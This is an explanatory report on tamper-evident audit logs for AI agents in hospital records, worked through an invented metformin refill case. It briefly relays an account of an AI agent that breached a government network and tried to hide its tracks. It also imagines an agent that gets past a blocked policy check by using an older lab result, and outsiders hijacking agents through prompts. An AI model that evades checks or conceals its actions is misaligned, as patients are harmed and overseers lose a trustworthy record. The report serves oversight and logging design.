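# Immutable audit logs and blockchain anchoring for AI agents in clinical systems

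## AI agents in health records and the audit trails that record them

An audit log is a time-ordered record of who or what did what to which data. Organisations keep such logs so that someone can examine them later, for example after a complaint or a suspected breach. In practice, calling an audit log "immutable" means that a later change would leave a detectable mismatch, that the storage blocks overwriting, or that several parties hold copies. These are weaker guarantees than the literal meaning, that nobody can change the log. With anchoring, the keeper of the log also lodges a short fingerprint of it with an outside party or on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers hold in common), so that the keeper cannot replace the log undetected.

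Immutable audit logs and blockchain anchoring have a new use in hospitals, where AI agents have begun to read patients' charts, draft notes and prepare orders. If an agent contributed to a treatment that went wrong, the log may be the only record of what the agent did.

### Health records and agents

An electronic health record (EHR) is the system in which a health provider keeps patients' orders and charts, which hold laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses, allergies and clinicians' notes from each visit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that about 96% of American nonfederal acute-care hospitals had an EHR in 2021. Epic, the largest vendor, has 43.7% of the acute-care market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

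An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps through tools. Tools are functions the agent can call, for example to fetch a patient's laboratory results or create an order. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is building AI agents into its EHR*, Sean McGunigal, Epic's director of AI, explained that older software has the steps of a workflow written into its code, but "we instead give an agent a purpose."

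WesternU's training guide, *Getting Started with Epic*, describes how prescription refill requests are handled without an agent. The system checks a fixed list of criteria about the drug and the patient, and the request passes if it meets all of them. A clinician then approves, refuses or edits it. An agent with the purpose "handle refill requests" would instead decide for itself which results to look up and how far back to look.

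### How far deployment has gone

Most AI now used in EHRs drafts text for a person to check. Epic's *Real results right now* (2026) claims that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but that figure covers every kind of AI feature. Fierce Healthcare reported from Epic's August meeting that over 300 organisations use chart summaries. Epic's charting tool listens to a visit, drafts the note and queues orders based on the conversation. Seven organisations had adopted it at its launch in February, according to TechTarget's *Navigating the regulatory pitfalls of AI charting*. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, another Epic tool drafts messages that explain test results to patients, and clinicians edit them.

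The word "agent" in a product's name doesn't reliably indicate what the software can do. Oracle's "Clinical AI Agent" drafts notes for clinicians to review, edit and sign (Oracle, 2026). TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* describes a version for nurses that adds voice commands, summaries and spoken charting. Neither source describes the software sending an order.

Agents that change records mostly do clerical work. Amazon Connect Health confirms a caller's identity, checks insurance and books the appointment during the call, according to TechTarget's *AWS Unveils Amazon Connect Health*. At MUSC Health, a voice agent connected to Epic looks up prescription status and logs refill requests, according to the trade publication HIT Consultant. Logging a request adds to the record but does not prescribe medication.

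Epic also has a platform, Agent Factory, that lets hospitals build agents without writing code. Early adopters have it now, and general release is due in 2027. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes one adopter, Advocate Health, as live with "autonomous agents" in inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart preparation. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) reports that the pharmacy agent writes summaries that help pharmacists verify orders, which is less than Epic's description suggests, and that other agents handle parts of scheduling and patient messages. Oracle lists its own agents for scheduling, referrals and intake as "planned".

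Hospital executives are cautious too. Jane Moran of Mass General Brigham told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Health systems scale AI agents*, that "we haven't broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents yet", and a Northwestern Medicine executive placed high-stakes clinical use "in the first inning". A later survey looks more dramatic. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reports that 28% of health organisations have agents in production and another 44% are piloting or testing them. The respondents were 250 security and AI officials, the sponsor was a security company, and the figure lumps appointment bots together with anything clinical, so it is compatible with what the executives say. (In the same survey, 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval.)

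The closest example of a prescribing agent operates outside hospitals. Since January 2026, a Utah pilot has let Doctronic's AI system handle prescription renewals under an agreement that relaxes state rules. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. As of July, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

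### What an audit log records

An EHR writes its audit log in the background. When a nurse opens a patient's laboratory results, the system adds an entry with her user name, the patient, the action and the time. The results themselves are in the patient's chart, and a clinician treating the patient would seldom have reason to look at the log.

The hospital or vendor that runs the system normally keeps the log. Privacy staff search it for employees who opened charts without a legitimate reason. Lawyers ask for it in malpractice suits, and researchers have used such logs to study how clinicians work. Scrutiny of AI often starts with a health organisation's own board. An auditor interviewed in IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit* says that an organisation is more likely to face an audit from its board than one under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

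Engineers who build agents keep another record, the debugging trace. It may hold the instructions the model received, the text it retrieved, its intermediate output and any error messages. Engineers use it to repair the software and need not keep it for every run. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a logging standard called MedLog in which this material is optional. A hospital could collect it continuously, for a random sample of runs, or only when some sign of risk triggers collection. The trace an investigator needs may therefore not exist.

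Ordinary audit logs may not help much either. Noori and colleagues, one of whom works at Epic, state that EHR audit logs do not capture the use of AI models, and that there is no broadly adopted standard for recording each use of AI in clinical care.

An AI agent's actions are harder to reconstruct than those of the automated jobs hospitals have long run on their records. Those jobs follow fixed steps, which an investigator can read in the code. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so the code alone does not show what it did on a given day. The investigator also cannot rely on questioning the agent, as they might ask a nurse to explain what she saw on the screen. If asked a month later, the model generates a new answer, which may not match what happened.

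Even a simple log entry such as "user opened laboratory results" is harder to interpret when the user is an AI agent. For a person, the entry means that the results were on the screen, but for an agent it may mean that the EHR returned twelve results and other software passed only the first three to the model.

An audit log may not show who acted, because an agent may work under a clinician's account instead of its own. The log could then show a doctor opening forty results in a minute, but not whether she or the software opened them. The account name also may not show whose instructions the agent was following. Experts cited by Bettelheim warn that an outsider could take control of a physician's agent by feeding it prompts. The same article relays a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government network in the summer of 2026 and appeared to try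 to hide its tracks. If that account is right, it is a reason not to let an agent edit its own log.

### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every method for protecting a log uses two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short string that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and any change gives a different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the string begins 185f8db3. Nobody can calculate the word from the string, but anyone who guesses the word can check the guess by hashing it.

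If a hospital hashes a log entry today and someone later changes "27" to "57" in it, the entry's new hash will not match the stored one. This check works only if that person cannot also replace the stored hash, since a replacement could be made to match the altered entry.

A digital signature links data to the holder of a secret key. The signer has two mathematically related numbers, called keys, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Suppose a doctor approves "metformin 500 mg, twice daily, 90 days". Her software combines that text with her private key to produce a signature, and the pharmacy checks the signature against the text with her public key. If someone has changed 500 to 850 on the way, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody used her key on exactly that text, but not that she read it first.

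### A disputed refill

The running example is an invented case involving metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes. In patients with poor kidney function, metformin can raise the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) approximates how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. The American drug regulator required labels to rule out metformin at an eGFR below 30 (FDA, 2016). If a patient's eGFR falls below 45 during treatment, the prescriber should weigh whether to continue, and every patient on the drug needs a test at least once a year. Salix's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the label for one brand, gives the same limit of 30.

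The invented patient has taken metformin for years. Eleven months ago her eGFR was 54. Six days ago a new blood test put it at 27. On Monday morning she asks for a refill through the hospital's website, and an agent takes up the request:

1. The agent reads the request.
2. It reads a kidney-function result in her chart.
3. It proposes an order for another 90 days of metformin.
4. It obtains a clinician's approval.
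5. It sends the order to the pharmacy.

Three weeks later the patient is in hospital with lactic acidosis. The audit log has an entry for step 2, but the parties dispute whether the agent read the latest result, which would have ruled the drug out. If it read only the older one, the refill would have looked routine, since 54 is well above 45 and the test was less than a year old.

Each party has its own stake in the answer. The patient wants to know why nobody stopped the order. The clinician may say that she approved what the agent showed her, which included a kidney value of 54. The agent's vendor may say that the EHR returned an out-of-date result, and the EHR vendor may reply that the EHR returned both results and the agent ignored one. A regulator will want to know whether other patients are at risk. The hospital is in the most awkward position, because it runs the agent, may owe the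 patient compensation, and keeps the log that everyone else must rely on.

At least one company, Doctronic, has tried to settle such disputes in advance. Its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

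Suppose the hospital produces its log, and the entry for step 2 shows the agent reading the result of 27. The patient's lawyer would ask four questions. Has anyone changed the record since that Monday? Is anything missing from it, such as a second look-up or an error message? Did the model actually receive the value of 27, as the entry indicates? And would even a perfect record have prevented the harm, given that the order had gone to the pharmacy before anyone opened the log?

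## What the record of an agent's action must contain

The refill dispute depends on which of two kidney results the model received. A log can show this only if the software recorded it at the time, and standard log entry formats do not always require that.

### Formats that health systems already have

The standards organisation HL7 publishes FHIR, a set of standard forms that different systems use to exchange clinical data, such as laboratory results and medication orders. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines the form for a log entry. Its design comes from Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA), a profile by the industry body Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) that combines audit records with secure transport and access control.

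An AuditEvent has fields for the type of event, the action, when it happened, when the software recorded it and whether it succeeded. Other fields hold the patient, the purpose, the order or request behind the event, the actors involved, the system reporting it and the data used. HL7 calls every actor an "agent", whether a person, organisation, device or piece of software, so the existing fields can record an AI agent.

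Of these fields, a valid entry needs only a type, a recording time, one identified actor and an identified reporter. The entry for step 2 of the refill could therefore show that the refill agent read something at 9:14 without identifying the patient or the result. If the software does fill in the data field, HL7 asks for a reference to a specific version of the item, so that the entry still shows which version the agent read if the laboratory later corrects the result.

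The form is weaker at showing that one actor worked for another. It lists the actors side by side, with a yes/no flag for whether each one initiated the event, but has no field that links an agent to the person it is acting for. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* (2025), which is still in trial use, partly fills this gap for systems that use OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your data" screens. With OAuth, a person gives permission at an authorization server, which issues the software a token to use in place of her password. Under the IHE pattern, the log entry lists the user, the application and the token's identifier. But the pattern always sets the user's initiator flag to "true", so if an agent used a doctor's token to open forty results of its own choosing, all forty entries would mark the doctor as the initiator.

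HL7 also expects several systems to record the same event, and treats a missing or conflicting entry as a warning sign. For step 2, if the EHR recorded returning two kidney results but the agent's software recorded receiving one, an investigator would know where to look.

A second FHIR form, Provenance, describes how a piece of data reached its current state. In the refill case, it would accompany the order created in step 3. The look-up in step 2 calls for an AuditEvent because it changed nothing in the chart.

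HL7 is now writing rules for using these forms with AI. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires every piece of data that AI influenced to carry the label AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence Asserted". A fuller Provenance record, with the model, its input and its output, is optional. One Provenance record in the guide lists GitHub Copilot as author and a named person as verifier. The same pattern would suit an agent that drafts an order and a doctor who signs it. The guide has been through a ballot, but HL7 describes the current working copy as "not an authorized publication". Some use has already begun. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a software vendor's event page, lists a live rollout in German outpatient care. HL7 Austria's *EU_AIAuditEvent* (2026) is an early draft of an AuditEvent for AI.

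Under the guide's minimum, the metformin order would carry the label. A pharmacist could see that AI had taken part, but not which kidney result it had used.

### MedLog and the Agent Flight Recorder

MedLog, a research proposal that Noori and colleagues have tried in four clinical deployments, creates one record each time software calls a model. The software sends the first part of the record when the call starts and adds the rest later under the same identifier, so a record exists even if the call fails.

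*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) instead uses one record for each action, which can be a tool call, approval, delegation or outside effect. An agent might call its model several times before it takes a single action, so the two systems would divide the same refill into records differently.

The table matches MedLog's nine fields and the Flight Recorder's eight to the facts an investigator would want.

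| Fact | MedLog | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened, and in which run | Header | Kept outside the eight fields, as a time and sequence number |
| Which model and code ran | Model instance | Code provenance (hashes of the agent's code and tools) |
| Who or what asked for it | User identity | Delegation provenance, for requests from other agents |
| Which patient it concerned | Target identity | No separate field |
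| What information the model used | Inputs | Context provenance |
| How the model reached its answer | Internal artifacts (optional) | Left out on purpose |
| What the model produced | Outputs | Intent (the proposed action) |
| Which automatic checks ran | No separate field | Policy evaluation |
| Who approved it | No separate field | Human approval |
| What the software then did | No separate field | Execution |
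| What changed as a result | Outcomes (clinical actions and results) | Effects (the system's response or error) |
| What users thought of it | User feedback | No separate field |

The Flight Recorder records intent and execution separately because other software sits between the model and the outside world. If the model proposes 500 mg and a faulty tool sends 850 mg, a log that holds only the final order makes the error look like the model's. MedLog has the advantage of linking its records to the patient and what happened to her afterwards. The Flight Recorder's code hashes also can't detect a change of model when a vendor hosts it, because the vendor can replace the model while the hospital's code stays the same.

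Neither schema guarantees that a reviewer can identify the kidney result the agent retrieved. Noori and colleagues ask for the prompt under "inputs", but they list text retrieved during the run under artifacts, which a hospital need not collect. The Flight Recorder makes the sources a core part of the record, with a hash of each. The hash identifies the result only if the hospital still has the original to compare it with.

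The two teams disagree about reasoning traces, the text that some models write before they answer. For workflows that someone may need to reconstruct, MedLog allows the artifacts to include these traces, along with confidence scores and exchanges between agents. In the refill case, an investigator who read "latest eGFR is 54, no change needed" in the trace would know to check the look-up in step 2.

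The Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, keeps the action that the model proposed and drops the text that led up to it. The form of that text varies between providers and between versions of a model, so it makes a poor long-term record. It also raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

The case for leaving traces out is stronger for a permanent log. A copy of the input shows every value the model received, whereas a trace that mentions 54 does not show whether the model received other values too. Traces are still useful for finding faults, and a hospital could keep them for a shorter time in a separate store.

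### One missing field

A longer log does not make up for a field that its designers left out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states this as a formal proposition about rules that a computer can check against a log, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Each check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the log does not contain enough information to decide.

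If a field needed to check a rule is missing from the records of every step that could supply it, the check returns "undecidable". Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice because a log format applies to every run. When the format lacks a field, nobody can check any rule that depends on it, however many events the system logs.

Suppose the hospital requires the refill agent to use the patient's most recent eGFR. To check this, an auditor needs to know which results were in the chart at the time and which one the agent read. If the entry for step 2 records only the agent, the patient, the time and the words "read laboratory results", it would be identical whether the agent read the eGFR of 27 and ignored it or read only the eGFR of 54. With entries like this, the hospital could not check the rule for any patient with more than one result on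 file. Adding a version-specific reference to the result, which FHIR already has a place for, would fix this.

Even a detailed entry can mislead without the steps around it. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the content and tries again. A refill agent might likewise propose an order, have it blocked because of the 27, then find the 54 further back in the chart and use it to pass the check. The record of the second attempt alone would not show that the first was blocked, so the log must include both.

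A missing log entry is also ambiguous. If the log has no entry for an approval, perhaps nobody approved the order, or perhaps the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to distinguish these cases, but they leave the question open.

The proposition covers only rules that a computer can check. Whether a 90-day supply was sensible for this patient is a clinical judgement, which a fuller log would inform but not replace.

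Separate, named fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs and compared keyword searches of plain JSON, a common text format for data, with look-ups by field. A keyword search for the safety check that mattered returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, so its precision (the share of returned entries that are relevant) was 0.013. A search for the delegation behind a harmful action returned 13 entries, again with one relevant (0.077). Looking up the field gave a precision of 1.0 in both cases. The structured entries took up more space, at 476 bytes each compared with 272 for plain JSON.

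These figures probably overstate what a hospital would gain. The scenarios were synthetic, the researchers wrote the queries, and plain JSON is a weak baseline because mature audit products already store many details in searchable fields. The researchers also attribute part of the improvement to the search software. The test does support the modest point that an investigator who can ask for "rule check: kidney function" will read fewer irrelevant entries than one who must search by keyword.

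### Who acted

The simplest way to connect an agent to an EHR is to let it sign in as a clinician, so that the EHR applies her permissions. However, this mixes the agent's look-ups with hers. It would also falsely attribute step 2 of the refill to the doctor, when the patient's request started the run on Monday morning and the agent read the chart before any clinician was involved.

When several programs or staff share one service account, a record that names only the account doesn't show which of them acted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose mail system shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's own log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Service accounts also tend to have broad access. In *AI agents on FHIR*, the vendor Fire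 Arrow warns against giving an agent such an account and relying on instructions in the prompt to limit what it reads. For an agent that answers a user's questions, the vendor recommends passing along the user's own token, so that the user's access rules apply.

The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work with existing internet standards, in an arrangement called an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Every agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists, and credentials that prove the identifier belongs to it. The credentials expire, and the language model never has access to them, so an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing them.

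When an agent acts for a person, its OAuth token names both the agent and the person who delegated the authority. When it acts on its own behalf, it obtains a token without a user. The refill agent could read the chart in step 2 under its own authority and send the order in step 5 under the doctor's, and the log would show whose authority it used for each step.

AIMS is unfinished. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. At a meeting in June, a participant who supported the work said that it "feels more like shopping list of standards" and that the relation between its parts was unclear, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related draft, adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents per customer and adds a rule against reassigning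 an agent's identifier. If a hospital retired one agent and gave its identifier to another, an old log entry could appear to implicate the wrong software.

Identity is harder to track when agents pass work to each other. Suppose an intake agent reads a patient's message and hands the refill to a second agent, which asks a third to contact the pharmacy. The pharmacy's log would show only the third agent. MedLog requires the identity of the process that called the model and, "when possible", the people or programs further up the chain. The Flight Recorder stores the requesting agent's identity, the scope of the authority it passed on, and a hash of the record containing its request. An investigator can follow those hashes back to the patient's message.

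For requests between organisations, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token that states the scope of authority, since the receiving organisation could otherwise record any authority in its log. There is no settled standard for this, but slides from an IETF working-group meeting list "per-hop delegation", a record of authority at each handover, among proposals for new work.

### Who approved

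In step 4 the agent obtains a clinician's approval. A log entry written by the agent's own software is weak evidence of that approval. The agent may show the clinician a summary and log her click on an "approve" button, but a bug or a dishonest vendor could create the same entry without a click. Even an accurate entry may contain only "approved" and leave out the dose.

Kasselman and colleagues state that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". In their design, the agent must turn the doctor's decision into a grant from a separate authorization server. The server could, for example, send a request to her phone, where she would approve or refuse it outside the agent's interface. They acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this step does not map well to approvals an agent needs in the middle of a task, such as those the refill agent needs.

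Zhao uses an invented case to show why the separation matters. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires a prior grant for each email with an attachment, specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash. For one email, the authorization server recorded a grant at 10:02:11, and the mail system recorded delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash. These records from separate systems show that the email complied. Another email has a confirmation in the agent's chat interface but no grant on the server. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. The missing grant does not show that the user never meant to send the email.

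Zhao derives an authorization condition from this. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with its "effect-setting arguments", the values that determine what the action does. For the refill, these include the drug, the dose and the patient. To confirm that the agent always followed the policy, an auditor needs every approval, with those values, to appear in a record that neither the agent nor the team running it controls. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. The doctor approved the order in only one of them, but the agent's log contains an approval in both. If no independent record distinguishes them, the auditor sees the same evidence in both cases, so any method that confirms compliance in the first will wrongly confirm it in the second.

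The condition concerns what an auditor can establish under these assumptions. A court might still give some weight to a logged click, particularly if nobody had a reason to fake it. But in the refill case the hospital runs the agent and has a stake in showing that a doctor approved, so its position would be much weaker with a logged click than with a grant.

Zhao also finds a gap in AIMS. The minimum AIMS log entry covers the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the action requested and the decision on it, the time, any assessment of risk and any later withdrawal of access. It does not require the arguments that set the action's effect. A hospital could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the refill agent had permission to send a prescription, without recording the drug. Under the proposition in *Auditable Agents*, every rule about doses would then be undecidable.

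FHIR has a precedent for having the system that makes a decision record it. HL7's *FASTConsentAuditEvent* covers requests for patient information that depend on the patient's consent, and the system that checks the consent creates the log entry. An EHR could similarly create the log entry for a prescription if the doctor signs the order there and the agent cannot use her login.

A doctor who must approve every action may stop reading the requests when dozens of them are nearly identical. Zhao proposes a grant that covers a defined batch of actions. A doctor could approve twelve refills at once, with each drug, dose and patient listed, and an auditor could still check each order against the list.

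In the refill dispute, the clinician says that the agent showed her a kidney value of 54. A grant bound to the drug, dose and patient proves that she approved the order, but it cannot confirm this because it does not include the summary she relied on. The Flight Recorder's approval field therefore includes the prompt shown to the approver. The hospital would need to keep that screen, or a hash of it along with a stored copy, though neither would show whether she read it.

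### A complete record for step 5

The record below combines these requirements for the moment the agent sends the order to the pharmacy. The names and values are invented. In this example, the EHR returned both kidney results, but the agent's software passed only the older one to the model. The last column lists the component that writes each entry. Every outgoing order must pass through the gateway, a component outside the agent team's control.

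| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Run 2071, step 5; follows the approval in step 4 | Agent's software |
| Time | Monday 14 September 2026, 09:16:42 | Gateway |
| Agent | refill-agent-07, its own identity | Gateway |
| Software | Agent version 2.4; model name and version; version of the instructions | Agent's software |
| Origin | Patient's request through the website, 08:51 | Hospital website |
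| Acting for | Dr Lena Ortiz, for this step only | Authorization server |
| Patient | Hospital number 40718 | EHR |
| Results returned in step 2 | eGFR 27 (8 September 2026) and eGFR 54 (14 October 2025), each with its version number | EHR |
| Results passed to the model | eGFR 54 only | Agent's software |
| Action proposed | Metformin 500 mg, twice daily, 90 days, 180 tablets | Agent's software |
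| Rule check | "No metformin if eGFR is below 30", version 6: passed, using the value 54 from the agent | Gateway |
| Approval | Grant 884, issued 09:15:58, for this drug, dose, quantity, patient and pharmacy | Authorization server |
| Screen shown to the doctor | Stored copy and its hash; includes "eGFR 54" | Authorization server |
| Delegation to other agents | None | Agent's software |
| Action carried out | The exact message sent, with its hash; matches the proposal and the grant | Gateway |
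| Effect | Accepted by the pharmacy, receipt number 5526 | Gateway |
| Earlier attempts | None blocked or repeated | Gateway |
| Outcome | Blank at first; on 5 October 2026: admitted with lactic acidosis | Hospital |

With this record, the EHR vendor could show that its system returned the new result, and the doctor could show that the summary contained the old one. The rule check failed to stop the order because the gateway tested the value the agent supplied. If the gateway had fetched the latest result itself, it would have found the 27 and blocked the order.

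The row for results passed to the model is less trustworthy than the rows around it, because the agent's own software writes it and its contents matter most to the agent's vendor. A hospital could also route calls to the model through the gateway and take the entry from there.

The outcome, the patient's admission, becomes known three weeks after the rest of the record is logged. MedLog handles late information by adding a message that points to the original record, so the hospital can log the admission without editing the entry from the day of the refill.

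## How a log is made tamper-evident

The record for step 5 would help the patient's lawyer only if nobody rewrote it in the weeks between the refill and the dispute. A hospital might call its log "immutable", but that word covers four protections, and a different group of people can defeat each one.

### Four meanings of "immutable"

| Protection | How it works | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
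| Write-protected storage | The storage device refuses to overwrite or delete data | Someone who can reconfigure, replace or destroy the device |
| Append-only software | The database accepts new entries and offers no command for changing old ones | An administrator who can edit the underlying files or lift the restriction |
| Tamper evidence | Hashes in the log stop matching when an entry changes | Someone who can recalculate the hashes, if nobody else kept an earlier one |
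| Copies held by several parties | A change to one copy makes it differ from the rest | The holders acting together, or one administrator with access to every copy |

Hashes cannot stop anyone from deleting an entry. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that preventing deletion requires hardware that can write only once, such as a recordable CD or a paper printout. Crosby and Wallach note in their slides for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the security of "write only" appliances depends on their correct operation. A write-once disk also does not prevent false entries from being recorded.

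Nian and colleagues rank logs on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is a quick way to compare products, but it leaves out who holds the signing key. A hospital that holds its own signing key could reach the top level and still rewrite the log and sign it again.

"Immutable" is too strong a word even for blockchains, where many parties hold copies. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), an introduction from the American standards agency NIST, opens by describing them as "tamper evident and tamper resistant". An earlier NIST draft called them "immutable".

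### Writing each entry in one fixed form

A hash function works on bytes, so the software must first serialize each log entry, which means writing it out as a sequence of bytes. Two programs can serialize the same facts differently, and the resulting hashes will be completely different. For example, one might write `{"test":"eGFR","value":54}` and the other `{"value":54,"test":"eGFR"}`. Writing 54 as 54.0 would also change the hash.

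If a hospital moves its log to a new database that returns the fields in another order, every old entry will produce a different hash and look altered, even though its contents haven't changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this problem in their Flight Recorder by using deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format with strict rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. Any program that follows the rules produces the same bytes from the same entry, and therefore the same hash.

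Changing the list of fields can cause the same false alarm. On the PyPI page for his logging package, *waxseal*, a developer describes a production system that began hashing more fields without recording which version of the rules each row followed. Every older row then failed the check. The account is second-hand and names no company, but the error is easy to make. A hospital that adds a "delegation" field to its agent log needs to store a version number with each entry, so that someone checking the log five years later knows which fields to hash.

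### Chaining the entries

If the software only hashed each entry separately, someone could remove an entry along with its hash and leave no trace. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, entryᵢ is the serialized entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, h₀, such as a row of zeros. For the refill, the chain looks like this:

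| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient requests a refill | h₁ = H(entry₁, h₀) |
| 2 | Agent reads eGFR 54 | h₂ = H(entry₂, h₁) |
| 3 | Agent proposes metformin for 90 days | h₃ = H(entry₃, h₂) |
| 4 | Clinician approves | h₄ = H(entry₄, h₃) |
| 5 | Agent sends the order to the pharmacy | h₅ = H(entry₅, h₄) |

Suppose an administrator whose team set up the chart look-up later changes "54" to "27" in entry 2. The model would then appear to have received the new result and ignored it. Anyone who recalculates h₂ gets a different value from the stored one. If the administrator also replaces h₂, h₃ stops matching because it depends on the old h₂. To remove every mismatch, the administrator has to replace all the hashes from h₂ to h₅. Because h₅ depends on all five entries, a person who wrote it down on Monday could detect a change to any of them.

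The idea comes from work on dating documents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a way for an inventor to prove when she wrote something down, as she could with a bound laboratory notebook whose numbered pages are hard to remove. She sends a hash of her document to a time-stamping service, which returns a signed certificate. The certificate contains the hash, the time and details of the previous certificate the service issued, including a hash that links that certificate to the one before it.

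This linking constrains even a dishonest service. To back-date a document, the service would have to work its hash into certificates that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta concluded that the only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. An ordinary hospital log lacks this protection because the hospital holds every link itself, so no outsider has a certificate that could expose a fake chain.

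The software can also sign the latest hash. One signature on h₅ covers all five entries, since h₅ depends on each of them. The signature stops an outsider without the key from passing off a forged log as the hospital's, but the hospital has the key and can still sign a forged log of its own.

### Keys that the machine destroys

An intruder who takes over the logging machine may find the signing key there and use it to forge old entries. *Faster Yet Safer*, a paper on secure logging, cites a VMware Carbon Black survey in which 87% of respondents described log tampering as a top evasion tactic.

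Schneier and Kelsey dealt with this by giving every entry its own key. The logging machine shares a first secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere, and then does the following for each entry:

1. It calculates the entry's chain hash.
2. It combines the hash with the current key to produce a message authentication code (MAC), which nobody can calculate without the key, and stores the code with the entry.
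3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It permanently deletes the current key.

If an intruder breaks in on Tuesday, the only key on the machine is the one for the next entry. A hash cannot be reversed, so the intruder cannot work out Monday's keys or produce a valid code for a changed entry 2. Cryptographers call this property forward security or forward integrity. However, if the intruder arrives before the machine completes the last two steps, the newest entry is unprotected too.

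The trusted machine keeps the first key and can derive all the others from it, so it can check the whole log but could also forge it. Schneier and Kelsey discuss a variant in which an ordinary computer takes the trusted role, and they warn that an attacker who compromised that computer could alter entries wholesale. If a hospital's own IT department keeps the first key, the scheme protects the log from an intruder but gives no assurance to a patient who suspects the hospital itself.

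Ordinary logging software offers this method too. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a feature that derives each entry's key from the previous key and gives every entry a sequence number. It also keeps a running code over the whole archive in a separate file to reveal missing entries.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a long chain takes a lot of data. To confirm that entry 2 is in a log of 1,024 entries, the lawyer has to follow the chain from entry 2 to the latest hash. She needs the 1,022 later entries, or at least a hash of each, and most of those entries concern other patients.

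A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Take eight log entries, the five from the refill and three from another patient's appointment. The software builds the tree in layers:

- It hashes each entry separately, giving a₁ to a₈.
- It hashes neighbouring pairs, so that b₁₂ = H(a₁, a₂), and likewise for b₃₄, b₅₆ and b₇₈.
- It pairs those hashes in turn: c₁₄ = H(b₁₂, b₃₄) and c₅₈ = H(b₅₆, b₇₈).
- It hashes the last two together to get the root, r = H(c₁₄, c₅₈).

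To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the hospital gives the lawyer the entry and three hashes: a₁, b₃₄ and c₅₈. She hashes entry 2 to get a₂, then hashes a₁ and a₂ together to get b₁₂. Hashing b₁₂ with b₃₄ gives c₁₄, and hashing c₁₄ with c₅₈ gives the root. If her result matches a root she already had from a source she trusts, entry 2 was in the log in exactly that form. She doesn't need to read anything about the other patient. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates the same construction with four records and notes that changing any record changes a hash on every level above it.

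Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. The proof takes three hashes for eight entries and 20 for about a million. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach presented a version of the tree that also works for a log that keeps growing. They needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

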